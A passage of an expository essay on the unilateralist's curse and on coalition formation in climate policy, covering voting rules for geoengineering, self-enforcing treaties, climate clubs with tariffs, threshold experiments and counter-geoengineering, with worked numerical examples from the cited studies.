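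This discount applies to the fact that somebody objected, not to the reasons given, because anyone can check reasons such as a coal exporter's cost figures. The discount applies equally to supporters with an interest, such as a company that hopes to sell the aircraft. Some objectors have an interest because they would be harmed. Farmers who depend on the monsoon may object to any release that would shift it, even one that would benefit the world as a whole. Their objection is weak evidence about the overall balance, but it is good evidence that they would lose, and it gives them a claim to be heard or compensated. An actor may therefore need one list of those whose judgment it trusts and another of those to whom it owes a say.

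The percentages are hard to estimate. If a party has a long record, one can count how often it opposed plans that turned out well. A new kind of risk has no such record, and it is tempting to call every opponent self-interested.

### Dissenters who were right

Bostrom and colleagues admit that universal conformity might have made history worse. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. In the 2013 working paper, they concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the earth moves round the sun, and they call this implication embarrassing.

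They reply that people may remember the unilateralists who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who failed. Or unilateral action may have done more good than harm, because scholars used to be far too deferential and the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. The working paper adds that humanity may have been lucky. Luck is a poor explanation for thousands of separate successes, but these may all have been part of one large gamble on science and innovation that happened to succeed.

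These replies have different implications. If past outcomes were due to luck, actors should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, adopting the principle helps only where that deference has faded. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have faded in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality.

In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (2020), David Hornbein argues that the old pressures to conform are a permanent part of human life. He contends that unilateral action does far more good than harm in most fields. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, he thinks the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. On this view, those who want somebody to hold back should point to a specific harm.

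That is a reasonable demand, and meeting it would stop people from using the curse as an all-purpose argument for inaction. It would not settle the HIV case, though, where the researchers can all name the specific harm but disagree about whether the benefits outweigh it. Some of Hornbein's examples also have little bearing on the principle, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery in the United States, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. The slaveholders and the Nazis were not fellow altruists with a different estimate of the common good, so nobody following the principle would have counted their votes. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who pressed his colleagues to wash their hands, is a better example, since those colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live. But his case differs from that of a unilateralist who releases a pathogen, because other hospitals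 could choose to try handwashing and stop if it failed.

### Where institutions already exist

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start a major geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, because states usually handle such matters through long and tedious negotiations. The negotiators also share information and estimates, which counteracts the curse too.

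In other cases, institutions make individual caution unnecessary. In Armstrong's example, a researcher finds a promising malaria drug by computer screening, which also flags possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of drug development are designed to find such problems. Likewise, most new businesses may deserve to fail, but society benefits from the attempts. Davis (2020) suggests in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* that readers' votes may provide a similar safeguard on online forums by penalising harmful posts. This works only if readers reliably vote such posts down, and if a post reveals a secret, the votes come too late to protect it.

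Armstrong identifies three kinds of case in which existing safeguards are likely to fail. One is tail risks, extremely harmful events that are too rare for institutions to learn from. His example is research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own, so the group they consulted was likely to share their errors.

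His second category is under-regulated areas. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to control pollution, so nobody could catch the mistake of adding lead to petrol. The designer of leaded petrol should therefore have taken much more care. The third is new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance. A large technology company can introduce an innovation to so many people at once that regulators may find it hard to reverse. Armstrong thinks smaller companies need to worry less, because regulators can more easily deal with their products afterwards.

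In 2016, he named future artificial intelligence, not the systems of the time, as an example of all three at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise holds that the curse would apply to the companies developing the most advanced AI even if they were purely altruistic.

Armstrong's argument narrows the principle without refuting it. An actor can reasonably trust its own judgment when somebody competent will check the result before it does serious damage. But an actor who wants to go ahead is badly placed to determine alone whether such a check exists.

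### A vote for nations that want different amounts

Geoengineering has no such institution yet, and Weitzman proposes one. The nations he describes disagree because each has a different climate to protect and so prefers a different amount of cooling, not because some are mistaken about a common good. They therefore have no shared right answer for a vote to reveal, but a vote can still find the amount that does the least total harm.

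Weitzman assumes that every person loses λ for each unit of cooling above the amount they prefer, and 1 − λ for each unit below it. Since too much cooling may be more dangerous than too little, he sets λ, somewhat arbitrarily, at 3/4, which makes a unit too much three times as bad as a unit too little. Adding one unit then leaves each person who already has enough worse off by 3/4, and each person who wants at least one unit more better off by 1/4. The increase is worthwhile only if more than three quarters of people want it. Weitzman therefore requires a three-quarters majority to raise the level of cooling and only a quarter of the votes to lower it, and he proves that under his assumptions this rule reaches the best level.

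In an invented example, five nations with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. If any of them can act alone, the world gets 10. Under Weitzman's rule, four of the five support going from 0 to 1, which is enough. Only three support going from 1 to 2, so the level stays at 1. Counting each nation as one person, the total loss is 3.75 at 1 unit, 4.5 at the median nation's preferred 2 units, and 25.5 at 10 units.

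The proof depends on everyone having the same λ, but a low-lying country facing a flood may think too little cooling is far worse than too much. Weitzman calls the assumption very strong and his proposal almost surely naive. But his rule settles who belongs to the group, because every country has a vote whether or not it owns aircraft. The votes could be weighted by population, for instance.

The scheme doesn't settle why nations would join it. In the example, the nation that wants 10 units could get them by staying out, so the scheme fails unless that nation joins or the others can stop it. Weitzman's scheme includes penalties for disobeying the assembly, but he admits he has no good answer to why a country would agree to such limits. He thinks the scheme has one advantage over treaties to cut emissions, because cooling is so cheap that the parties would not first have to agree on who pays.

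## Which partners make a coalition hold together

Weitzman's voting scheme doesn't explain why any nation would join. Every agreement between sovereign states has this problem, because no third party can enforce it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore studied agreements that members' own interests are enough to sustain. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. In *On International Cooperation*, a survey of climate treaty theory, Harstad (2024) notes that much of this work borrows from economists' models of collusion between firms.

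The term "self-enforcing" can mislead because it refers to whether members want to belong, not to whether they keep their promises after joining, as McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) point out in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*.

### Three contributors out of ten

Suppose each of ten actors can give up 1 unit to provide 0.4 units to every actor, including itself. An actor that contributes alone loses 0.6, and two that contribute together lose 0.2 each. Three is the smallest group whose members gain, because each gives up 1 and receives 1.2.

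| Number contributing | Each contributor | Each non-contributor | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 27 |
| 10 | 3 | – | 30 |

The coalition of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two would lose by continuing to contribute, so they stop, and the leaver gets nothing instead of 0.2. An outsider gets 1.2 but would get only 0.6 as a fourth contributor, so it stays out. A coalition of four is not stable, because any member can raise its gain from 0.6 to 1.2 by leaving while the other three continue to contribute.

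The total gain is 9, compared with 30 if all ten contributed, and the seven outsiders receive 8.4 of the 9. The three members stay only because each is indispensable. If a contribution gave each actor 0.15 instead of 0.4, it would take seven members to make contributing worthwhile, and a coalition of seven would be stable. At 0.11 it would take all ten, but the total gain would be only 1. In this example, the largest coalitions therefore form when the possible total gain is smallest.

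As the number of actors grows, a stable coalition achieves a smaller share of the possible gain. With a hundred actors and a benefit of 0.4, three contributors still form a stable coalition, but they produce a gain of only 117 out of a possible 3,900. Barrett similarly found, using two different models, that agreements improve little on separate action when many countries share the resource.

Countries can also choose how much to contribute. Harstad uses a standard model in which each further emission cut costs more than the last and members cut by the amount best for the coalition as a whole. Each member therefore cuts more in a larger coalition. In suitable units, belonging to a coalition of m countries is worth (m − 1)²/2 to a member, and leaving it is worth (m − 1)(m − 2), because the remaining members still cut, though by less. Staying is at least as good as leaving only if m is three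 or fewer. At four, a member gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving. Making the cuts cheaper or the damage worse does not change this limit, because both values rise by the same factor. If ten countries share the problem, a coalition of three produces about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

### Why real treaties have more members

Thirty-seven countries committed to emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, although Canada withdrew in 2011, and nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. Economists have called the mismatch between theory and this level of participation the "Paradox of International Agreements".

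One explanation is that large treaties require little of their members. Suppose that members in Harstad's standard model agree to make only two ninths of the extra cuts that would be best for their coalition. The temptation to leave then shrinks faster than the benefit of staying, and all ten countries are just willing to belong. Their total gain is 160 in the same units, compared with 48 when three countries make all the extra cuts that would be best for the three, and 405 when ten countries make all the extra cuts that would be best for the ten. A few committed partners will therefore not necessarily achieve more than many who each commit to less.

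The standard model also assumes that everyone else stays when one country leaves, which gives that country a great deal of power. If the ten actors in the earlier example agreed to disband as soon as anyone left, each would stay to get 3 rather than nothing. But this threat is not credible, because the remaining nine could still get 2.6 each by continuing to cooperate.

A more believable version assumes that members look further ahead. In a coalition of six, each member gets 1.4. If one leaves, the remaining five get 1 each, and any of them would do better to leave too and receive 1.2 once the coalition has shrunk to three. The same is true of any of the four who then remain. The first to leave therefore ends up with 1.2 instead of 1.4, so a farsighted member stays. The same reasoning makes a coalition of nine stable, with a total gain of 27. It requires members to predict several rounds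 of one another's departures correctly, which would be hard for governments.

Treaties can also be designed so that countries lose by staying out. A country that has already invested in clean energy finds emission cuts easier, so its partners press it to accept a tighter limit at the next negotiation. Expecting this, countries invest too little before they negotiate, which makes short treaties harmful. In Harstad's model, members choose how long their treaty lasts. If every expected member joins, they sign a long one. If a country stays out, the rest may sign a short one in the hope that it will join next time, and their low investment until then harms that country too. If a payoff next period is worth 90 per cent of one now, and the costs of saving energy and of building clean capacity are equally steep, the model allows up to 21 members instead of three. Reaching the higher number requires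 members to be willing to wait for a hold-out, and they won't be if the coalition is so large that one more member hardly matters.

The largest countries are worth pursuing first. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, a column about another coalition model, recommends negotiating only with the twenty or so largest emitters. In that model, emissions would fall even if the talks ended in two or three competing treaties.

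### Coalitions that shut willing partners out

A coalition that cuts emissions wants more members, but one that releases aerosols to cool the planet may want fewer. Releasing aerosols is so cheap that a coalition strong enough to act hardly needs another contributor, and a new member will want a say in how much to cool.

In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013) model coalition formation as a "global thermostat setting game". They use climate model results to work out how different amounts of cooling would affect different regions. They assume that a small actor could not sustain a harmful programme if world powers opposed it, so only a sufficiently powerful coalition can act. The coalition is exclusive, meaning it can refuse applicants, and it picks the amount of cooling that maximises its members'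 joint welfare. The coalitions that form are as small as possible while still powerful enough to act.

The five nations from the voting example, which want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling, illustrate why. Suppose that any three of them are powerful enough to act, and that a nation's loss grows with the square of the gap between what it wants and what it gets. A coalition then does best by choosing the average of what its members want. If the nations that want 1, 2 and 3 form a coalition, they choose 2. Admitting the nation that wants 10 would raise the level to 4, and admitting the one that wants 0 would lower it to 1.5. Either outsider would gain by joining, but its entry would leave two of the three original members worse off.

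*Geoengineering by coalition* (2013), a press release from the Carnegie Institution for Science, adds that a successful coalition would have reason to permanently exclude outsiders who want to join. Caldeira says in the release that such coalitions should remain open to all who want a voice, but this is his own view and not part of the technical result.

If any nation may join, the prediction reverses. All five nations join, and the level settles at 3.2. None then wants to leave, because leaving would move the average further from the level it prefers. *Turning the Global Thermostat* (2018), by Rickels, Quaas, Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, found that some countries would gain significantly from setting their own preferred level. Yet in a game with open membership that Rickels and others published in 2020, countries had such strong reasons to take part that a global agreement was the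 likely outcome. Whether a cooling coalition includes every country may therefore depend on who controls admission in its early days.

McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2023), in *International Climate Agreements Under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, object that the thermostat game avoids the free-driver problem by assuming that outsiders cannot release aerosols. This is a serious limitation, because without that assumption the nation that wants 10 units could defeat the coalition, as it could Weitzman's scheme. The assumption is more plausible for a long programme than for a single season's release, because other powers would have years to disrupt a long programme.

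The game also leaves out emission cuts, as Finus and Furini (2022) and others have complained. Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni (2023) include them in *SRM on the table* (SRM, or solar radiation management, is another name for this kind of cooling). They divide the world into 17 regions, treat a region's economic output as its power, and let a coalition release aerosols only if it has more than half of the total power. There are 1,853 coalitions that have this majority but would lose it if any member left.

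Without aerosols, only one of the 1,853 coalitions is stable, even on the generous assumption that the whole coalition collapses when a member leaves. With aerosols, between 493 and 666 are stable, depending on how harmful the side effects are. On the harsher assumption that the remaining members keep cooperating, aerosols raise the number from none to between 91 and 229. Aerosols make more coalitions stable because, as in the coalition of three out of ten, every member is indispensable, so one that leaves loses the cooling as well. None of the coalitions Pezzoli and colleagues tested had reason to grow, though in their test a single member's objection was enough to keep a newcomer out.

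These results do not show that aerosols are a good way to build climate alliances. Most of the cooling comes from the aerosols and little from extra emission cuts. Regions also refuse to join for different reasons. China typically refuses when a coalition would demand expensive emission cuts, while Canada refuses when its partners are hot countries that want a lot of cooling. More aerosols would therefore make a coalition more attractive to China but less attractive to Canada.

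McEvoy and colleagues describe a way the same technology can strengthen a treaty. In their model, the treaty covers only emissions, and any country may release aerosols. The more the world cuts emissions, the less cooling each country wants. A country that fears too much cooling can therefore join the treaty and cut more so that the free driver wants less cooling. If this "anti-driver" incentive is strong enough, the treaty gains members and becomes more ambitious. If all countries want the same amount of cooling, the incentive is absent and the largest stable coalition again has three members.

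### When missing a target may cost everything

In the cases so far, each contribution helps a little regardless of what others do. Some dangers instead have a threshold, and an effort that falls short of it may achieve almost nothing. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with such a threshold. Six students each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever money they had left. If it did not, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

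Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent and none when it was 10 per cent. A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed kept an average of €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. The groups that faced a 10 per cent risk therefore had no financial reason to reach the target. Half the groups that faced a 90 per cent risk fell short even though everyone in them had good reason to succeed.

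In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15 or, in another version, a random amount between €10 and €20. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Eighteen of the twenty groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

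In twenty other groups, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200. None of these groups escaped. Players in these groups pledged slightly more than players who knew the threshold, but bought about half as many chips.

The difference comes from the prices. When the threshold is known to be 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can save €6 by buying none, but loses €15 as a result. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the group has already bought all its cheap chips, one more chip costs €1 and lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth about €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group. No single player's contribution is decisive any longer, and the players are back in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Emmerling (2020) describes a more favourable case, in which avoiding a sufficiently damaging threshold is in each country's own interest and an agreement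 only has to coordinate them.

A later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg shows how precisely players must know the threshold. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 80 per cent of groups succeeded when the threshold was known, 40 per cent when it lay between 145 and 155, and none when it lay between 140 and 160. Assuming the same prices and a loss of €15, a chip bought within the narrower range is worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than it costs, but one bought within the wider range is worth only €0.80.

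Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning can help a group that starts out uncertain about the threshold. They used a version of the six-player game in which players in a group that fell short lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Nine of ten groups paid in at least $120 when they knew this was the threshold, but only three of ten did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–$132, seven of ten reached $120. With so few groups, this improvement could be due to chance. Only two of the seven went on to reach $132, the total that guaranteed safety, which came to $22 per player.

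Smaller groups with their own targets may help. The idea comes from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that families, firms and towns can make progress on a global problem without waiting for a global treaty. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, gave groups of nine a target of €180. Some groups were split into three trios, whose members each earned up to €8 extra if their own trio contributed €60. These groups paid in significantly more than €180 on average, while undivided groups without the bonus did not. Because the bonus was new money, this result supports rewarding local effort more than it supports small groups as such. Groups split into trios without a bonus came close to the target on average, and letting the trios fine one another made no measurable difference.

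### Which outsiders are worth pursuing

An actor looking for partners can start by asking whether the willing ones could succeed alone. In the six-player game with a 90 per cent risk, four players could each pay €30 and keep €10, which is better than the €4 they could expect if they paid nothing and the group failed. They would have reason to resent the two who paid nothing and kept €40, but they would not need them. If three players paid nothing, the other three would have to pay everything they had. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, nine players could buy up to 180 chips, so they could reach a known threshold of 150 without the tenth. If the threshold were 200, any one player could prevent the group from reaching it.

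A particular hold-out matters when the others cannot make up its share, either because they lack the means or because the extra effort would be worse for them than the danger. It matters more when the threshold is uncertain, since the group has to aim higher to be safe.

The members can try paying a hold-out to join. In the ten-actor example, a fourth contributor loses 0.6 by joining and gives the other three 1.2 between them, so they could compensate it in full and still gain. But that leaves each original member with 0.4 and the newcomer with 1.2, so any of the original three would do better to leave while the rest carry on, or to demand payment too. Compensation works best when the existing members have already bound themselves or when only one outsider could plausibly ask for it. Alternatively, the members can make staying out more expensive, for instance with tariffs.

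A partner with different aims does no harm as long as it only adds effort. A country that cuts emissions to clean up its city air contributes as much to a climate coalition as one that cuts them because it fears floods. Different aims cause problems when the coalition has to choose a level, such as how much to cool the planet, and the partner has a say in the choice. Members can sometimes avoid this by forming separate coalitions for separate decisions, so that Canada, for example, helps to cut emissions but has no part in an aerosol programme. However, separating the decisions could mean losing emission cuts if a country such as China would accept them only as part of a package that includes cooling.

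A coalition that cannot act without another member should consider how far each candidate would move its decision. Suppose that four of the five nations in the cooling example now have to agree. The three that settled on 2 units must admit either the nation that wants none or the one that wants 10. Admitting the nation that wants 10 would raise the level to 4, while admitting the one that wants none would lower it only to 1.5, so the three should approach the nation that wants none.

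## Pressing those who do too little and stopping those who do too much

A coalition can also bring outsiders in by penalizing those that stay out, which makes it a club with penalties. In the ten-actor example, an outsider loses 0.6 by joining, however many others already contribute. A penalty of more than 0.6 on every non-contributor therefore makes joining the best choice for all seven outsiders. It also discourages members from leaving, because they would then face the penalty too. If all ten contribute, each gains 3 and none is penalized.

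### Making the threat credible

The penalty works only if outsiders believe that the members will impose it. Suppose that there are three members and that penalising each outsider reduces each member's payoff by 0.05. Penalising seven outsiders then reduces each member's payoff by 0.35, which is more than the 0.2 it gains from the coalition. Members who imposed the penalty would be better off with no coalition, and outsiders who realise this can ignore the threat. If a fourth member joined, each member would gain 0.6 from the coalition and lose 0.3 by penalising the six remaining outsiders, so it would still be better off than with no coalition.

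Even members that can bear the losses from penalising an outsider may not want to do it. Once the outsider has refused to join, a penalty hurts the members too and does not in itself produce a contribution. It is worth imposing only if the outsider may still give in or if other outsiders are watching.

A small club may also be unable to penalize outsiders enough to make them join. If each member of a club can make each outsider lose only 0.1, three members inflict a loss of 0.3, and an outsider would rather bear that than lose 0.6 by joining. Seven members inflict a loss of 0.7, so the three remaining outsiders join. The same penalty per member can therefore leave a club at three members or bring in and keep all ten, depending on how many it starts with.

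The founders could instead pay the first few outsiders to join and threaten only the rest. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* describes a model in which this sequence works best. Rewards are the main incentive while cooperation is low, and punishment becomes the main incentive once cooperation has reached a certain level. According to the study, climate agreements probably could not follow this sequence, because it is so hard for states to punish each other.

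Rewards can also start quarrels over who gets how much. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) gives the example of three regions that gain 300 from cooperating and can divide the gain by majority vote. If they plan to take 100 each, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on, so no division is stable. He therefore leaves payments between members out of his proposal, although he would exempt the poorest countries from its obligations.

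### A tariff that benefits the countries that impose it

Most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. If Europe puts sanctions on Russian energy companies, for example, Europeans will probably pay more for energy. Nordhaus proposes that a group of countries use a penalty that would benefit its members. They would agree on a minimum carbon price, which is what emitters pay per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. A small tariff can benefit a large importer because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling to it.

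He tests the idea in a model of fifteen regions, each of which cares only about its own income. A club counts as stable only if no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving together. He tries all 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 per cent.

In one example, the club has a carbon price of $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join.

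| US gain or loss, billions of dollars a year | If it joins | If it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff raises the United States' net benefit from joining by about $52 billion, but $36.7 billion of this would come from taxing imports from countries still outside the club. If every country joins, that gain disappears, and the remaining reason to stay is to avoid other members' tariffs. Nordhaus estimates that, with a 2 per cent tariff and every other region in the club, leaving would expose the United States to tariff damage of $10 billion a year. The emission cuts would cost it a net $8.2 billion, so staying would leave it only about $2 billion better off.

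In Nordhaus's climate club model, no region joins without a tariff on non-members. When he starts with a coalition of the countries that originally had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol and imposes no penalties, the coalition always collapses. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent is enough for full participation. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gain. At $100, some regions stay out even with a 10 per cent tariff.

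The difficulty at $100 is how far members must raise their carbon prices. Suppose a large country suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, the country would choose a carbon price of $2.50 on its own, and joining the club would mean raising it to $25. If a ton does $100 of damage, joining would mean raising the price from $10 to $100. Further emission cuts become increasingly expensive, while the tariff hurts no more than before. Most countries therefore stay out and accept the tariff, which does little harm because few countries are left to impose it. With medium tariffs, a club that requires a $100 price achieves a lower average carbon price worldwide than one that requires $50.

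A club can also make membership more attractive by making emission cuts cheaper. *Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus, 2021), which uses a later model covering many periods, finds that trade penalties and rapid progress in clean technology can together meet ambitious climate goals, but that neither is enough for deep cuts on its own. The cuts are too expensive for penalties to bring about without the technology, and countries still leave the cuts to others if there are no penalties.

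The 2015 model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allow for retaliation and use a more detailed model of trade and energy supply. In their model, the highest carbon price at which every country would still join is $53 a ton if the European Union and the United States are the club's founders, and world emissions fall by 18.6 per cent. If China is also a founder, the price rises to $89 and emissions fall by 28 per cent, about two thirds of the reduction under an ideal worldwide carbon price. A European Union acting alone could still achieve about a third of that reduction.

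These results support working with a large rival, even one with a weak climate policy. China's emissions matter a great deal, and access to its market also gives a club more power over other countries. If the European Union opposed China over its emissions from the start, it could lose the partner best able to help it press other countries.

### Asking less of outsiders

The United States and the European Union might not be able to recruit China or any other country. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes that a few large economies form a first tier and threaten tariffs to make other countries adopt a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. The first tier sets this fraction, the "match rate", as high as it can without provoking a trade war.

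Matching also gives the first tier a reason to do more, much as a matched donation encourages a donor to give. In the ten-actor example, a lone contributor gives up 1 and gets back only 0.4. If its contribution obliged the others to add two more between them, it would get back 1.2, more than it gave up.

Iverson finds that if the United States and the European Union formed the first tier, they would set a carbon price equal to 60 per cent of the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. The other countries would charge 43 per cent of that price. Total emission cuts would reach 32 per cent of the efficient level, compared with 7 per cent if every country acted separately. (These figures include his correction of a calibration error in an earlier version.) An ordinary club with only these two members would reach 9 per cent.

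The European Union could also form a stable first tier with Britain or with Australia, but Iverson thinks the United States is its natural partner, because small payments between members could make that arrangement better for everyone. He also finds that cuts fall to 16 per cent of the efficient level if the first-tier members cannot discipline each other, perhaps because one is too big to punish. All these results depend on his assumption about how much pressure other countries will tolerate before they retaliate, which is hard to know in advance.

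Iverson acknowledges that critics may call the scheme "neocolonial bullying", because rich countries would be pressing poorer ones to deal with a problem the rich mostly caused. He replies that somebody has to apply pressure, and that the second-tier countries gain most because they avoid climate damage while paying a lower carbon price. This is a fair point about the second tier as a whole, but in Nordhaus's model, South Africa and a group of countries he calls Eurasia lose in several versions of the club because their economies emit so much carbon for what they produce.

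### How existing border charges differ

A carbon border charge resembles a club tariff, but its size depends on the carbon emitted in making each imported product. An exporting country's government can avoid a club tariff by adopting the required policy. A border charge covers only emissions from making traded goods, so it gives that government much less reason to cut other emissions. Nordhaus gives the example of coal-fired electricity in the United States, a major source of emissions. The country exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so other countries' border charges would barely affect coal-fired generation.

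Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that even ideally designed border charges would reduce world emissions by only 1.3 per cent beyond what countries achieve separately, which is 3.4 per cent of the further reduction an ideal worldwide carbon price would bring. The charges in their model are based on industry averages, so a foreign factory that cleans up its production pays almost the same as before. And when the charges reduce demand for fossil fuels, the fuels become cheaper and countries without a carbon tax burn more of them.

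The European Union's charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), is mainly meant to make imports bear the same carbon price as European goods, according to *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*. But European institutions have repeatedly said that they also want it to prompt other countries to adopt equally strict policies. The review describes two ways to protect vulnerable countries, which are to charge them less or to give them money and technology to help them adapt. Under the EU's rules, importers owe the charge on goods such as steel and cement that enter from January 2026, but they do not have to buy the certificates used to pay it until 2027.

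A climate club with penalties is still only a proposal. In April 2026, *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (Tarr, 2026) outlined one intended to comply with World Trade Organization rules. Its members would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with goals every five years, and would apply special rules to carbon-intensive products traded with non-members.

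### Cancelling another country's cooling

A country that releases too much aerosol is called a free driver. Other countries could threaten it with tariffs, but they might also be able to cancel the cooling. In *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018) mention two ways to do this: neutralising the aerosols with another chemical or releasing a gas that warms the planet. They use game theory to study whether this ability would make the free driver more willing to compromise.

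Their basic model has two countries that want different temperatures. The countries can first agree on a moratorium, under which neither intervenes, or on a joint programme that minimises their combined losses. If they agree on neither, each chooses how much to cool or warm the planet without knowing the other's choice. A country's loss is (b/2) × (the gap between the temperature it wants and the one it gets)² + (c/2) × (the size of its own intervention)². The constants b and c measure how much a wrong temperature matters and how expensive an intervention is.

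Suppose that b is 2 and c is 1, a ratio close to the one that Heyen and colleagues estimate. Country A wants 2.8 degrees of cooling and B wants 1.2. Each country's best reply is to close two thirds of the gap between what it wants and what the other's intervention would produce. If B does nothing, A cools the planet by 1.87 degrees. This is too cold for B, so B warms the planet by 0.44 degrees if it can. A then has reason to cool more, and B has reason to warm more in response. The process settles when A cools by 2.4 degrees and B warms by 0.8, which leaves a net cooling of 1.6. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash.

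The table compares this case with one in which the countries disagree much more: A wants 4.5 degrees of cooling and B wants half a degree of warming.

| Outcome | A's loss, small disagreement | B's loss, small disagreement | A's loss, large disagreement | B's loss, large disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cools alone | 2.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Clash | 4.3 | 0.5 | 25.2 | 13.2 |
| Moratorium | 7.8 | 1.4 | 20.3 | 0.3 |
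| Joint programme | 1.4 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 |

When A and B disagree only slightly, B's ability to warm the planet leads to a clash. A would accept the joint programme, but B refuses because it would have to share the cost of more cooling than it wants. Both countries end up worse off than if B could not warm the planet. B would do better to commit to not responding, if A would believe the commitment.

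When the disagreement is large, the clash would cause such large losses that both countries prefer either agreement to it, but A wants the joint programme and B wants the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium prevails, because leaving the climate alone may be the obvious thing to agree on. The countries' combined loss is then 20.5, compared with 13.4 under the joint programme and 19 if A cools alone. B's ability to oppose A therefore leads to an agreement that is good for B but slightly worse overall than letting A act as a free driver.

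Heyen and colleagues estimate b at $17.95 billion and c at $8.35 billion per degree squared, and assume that the two countries want an average of 2.1 °C of cooling. With these values, their formulas give the following outcomes.

| Difference between the temperatures the countries want | If countries can only cool | If countries can also warm | Effect on combined welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.8 °C | Usually both cool separately | The same | None |
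| 0.8–1.9 °C | One cools alone | Clash | Worse |
| 1.9–2.0 °C | One cools alone | Joint programme | Better |
| 2.0–3.6 °C | Joint programme | Joint programme | None |
| 3.6–4.0 °C | Joint programme | Moratorium | Worse |
| 4.0–5.8 °C | One cools alone | Moratorium | Worse |
| Over 5.8 °C | One cools alone | Moratorium | Better |

The ability to counter a free driver by warming does harm over much of this range. But the results for differences above 3.6 °C depend on the assumption that the moratorium prevails. If the countries instead chose the joint programme whenever both preferred it to a clash, the ability to warm would do no harm when the difference exceeded 1.9 °C and would help when it exceeded 4 °C. Heyen and colleagues give the example of two countries that averaged 16 °C and 10 °C before industrialisation. Depending on how much each cares about its old climate, they might want temperatures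 3 or 6 °C apart.

The relative costs of cooling and warming matter too. Heyen and colleagues find that a joint programme has the best prospects when warming costs around five times as much as cooling, and a moratorium when it costs around a fifth as much as cooling. Clashes become more likely when the costs are extremely different, although warming eventually becomes so expensive that countries hardly use it and it makes little difference. In a version of the model with seven countries, the ability to warm also makes the free driver more willing to form a coalition with some of the others.

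In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues report a laboratory experiment in which groups whose members wanted different amounts of cooling produced too much of it, as the free-driver theory predicts. Letting players counteract one another led to heavy losses and very unequal earnings. The losses were worse in larger groups than in pairs.

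### When opposition leads to a bargain

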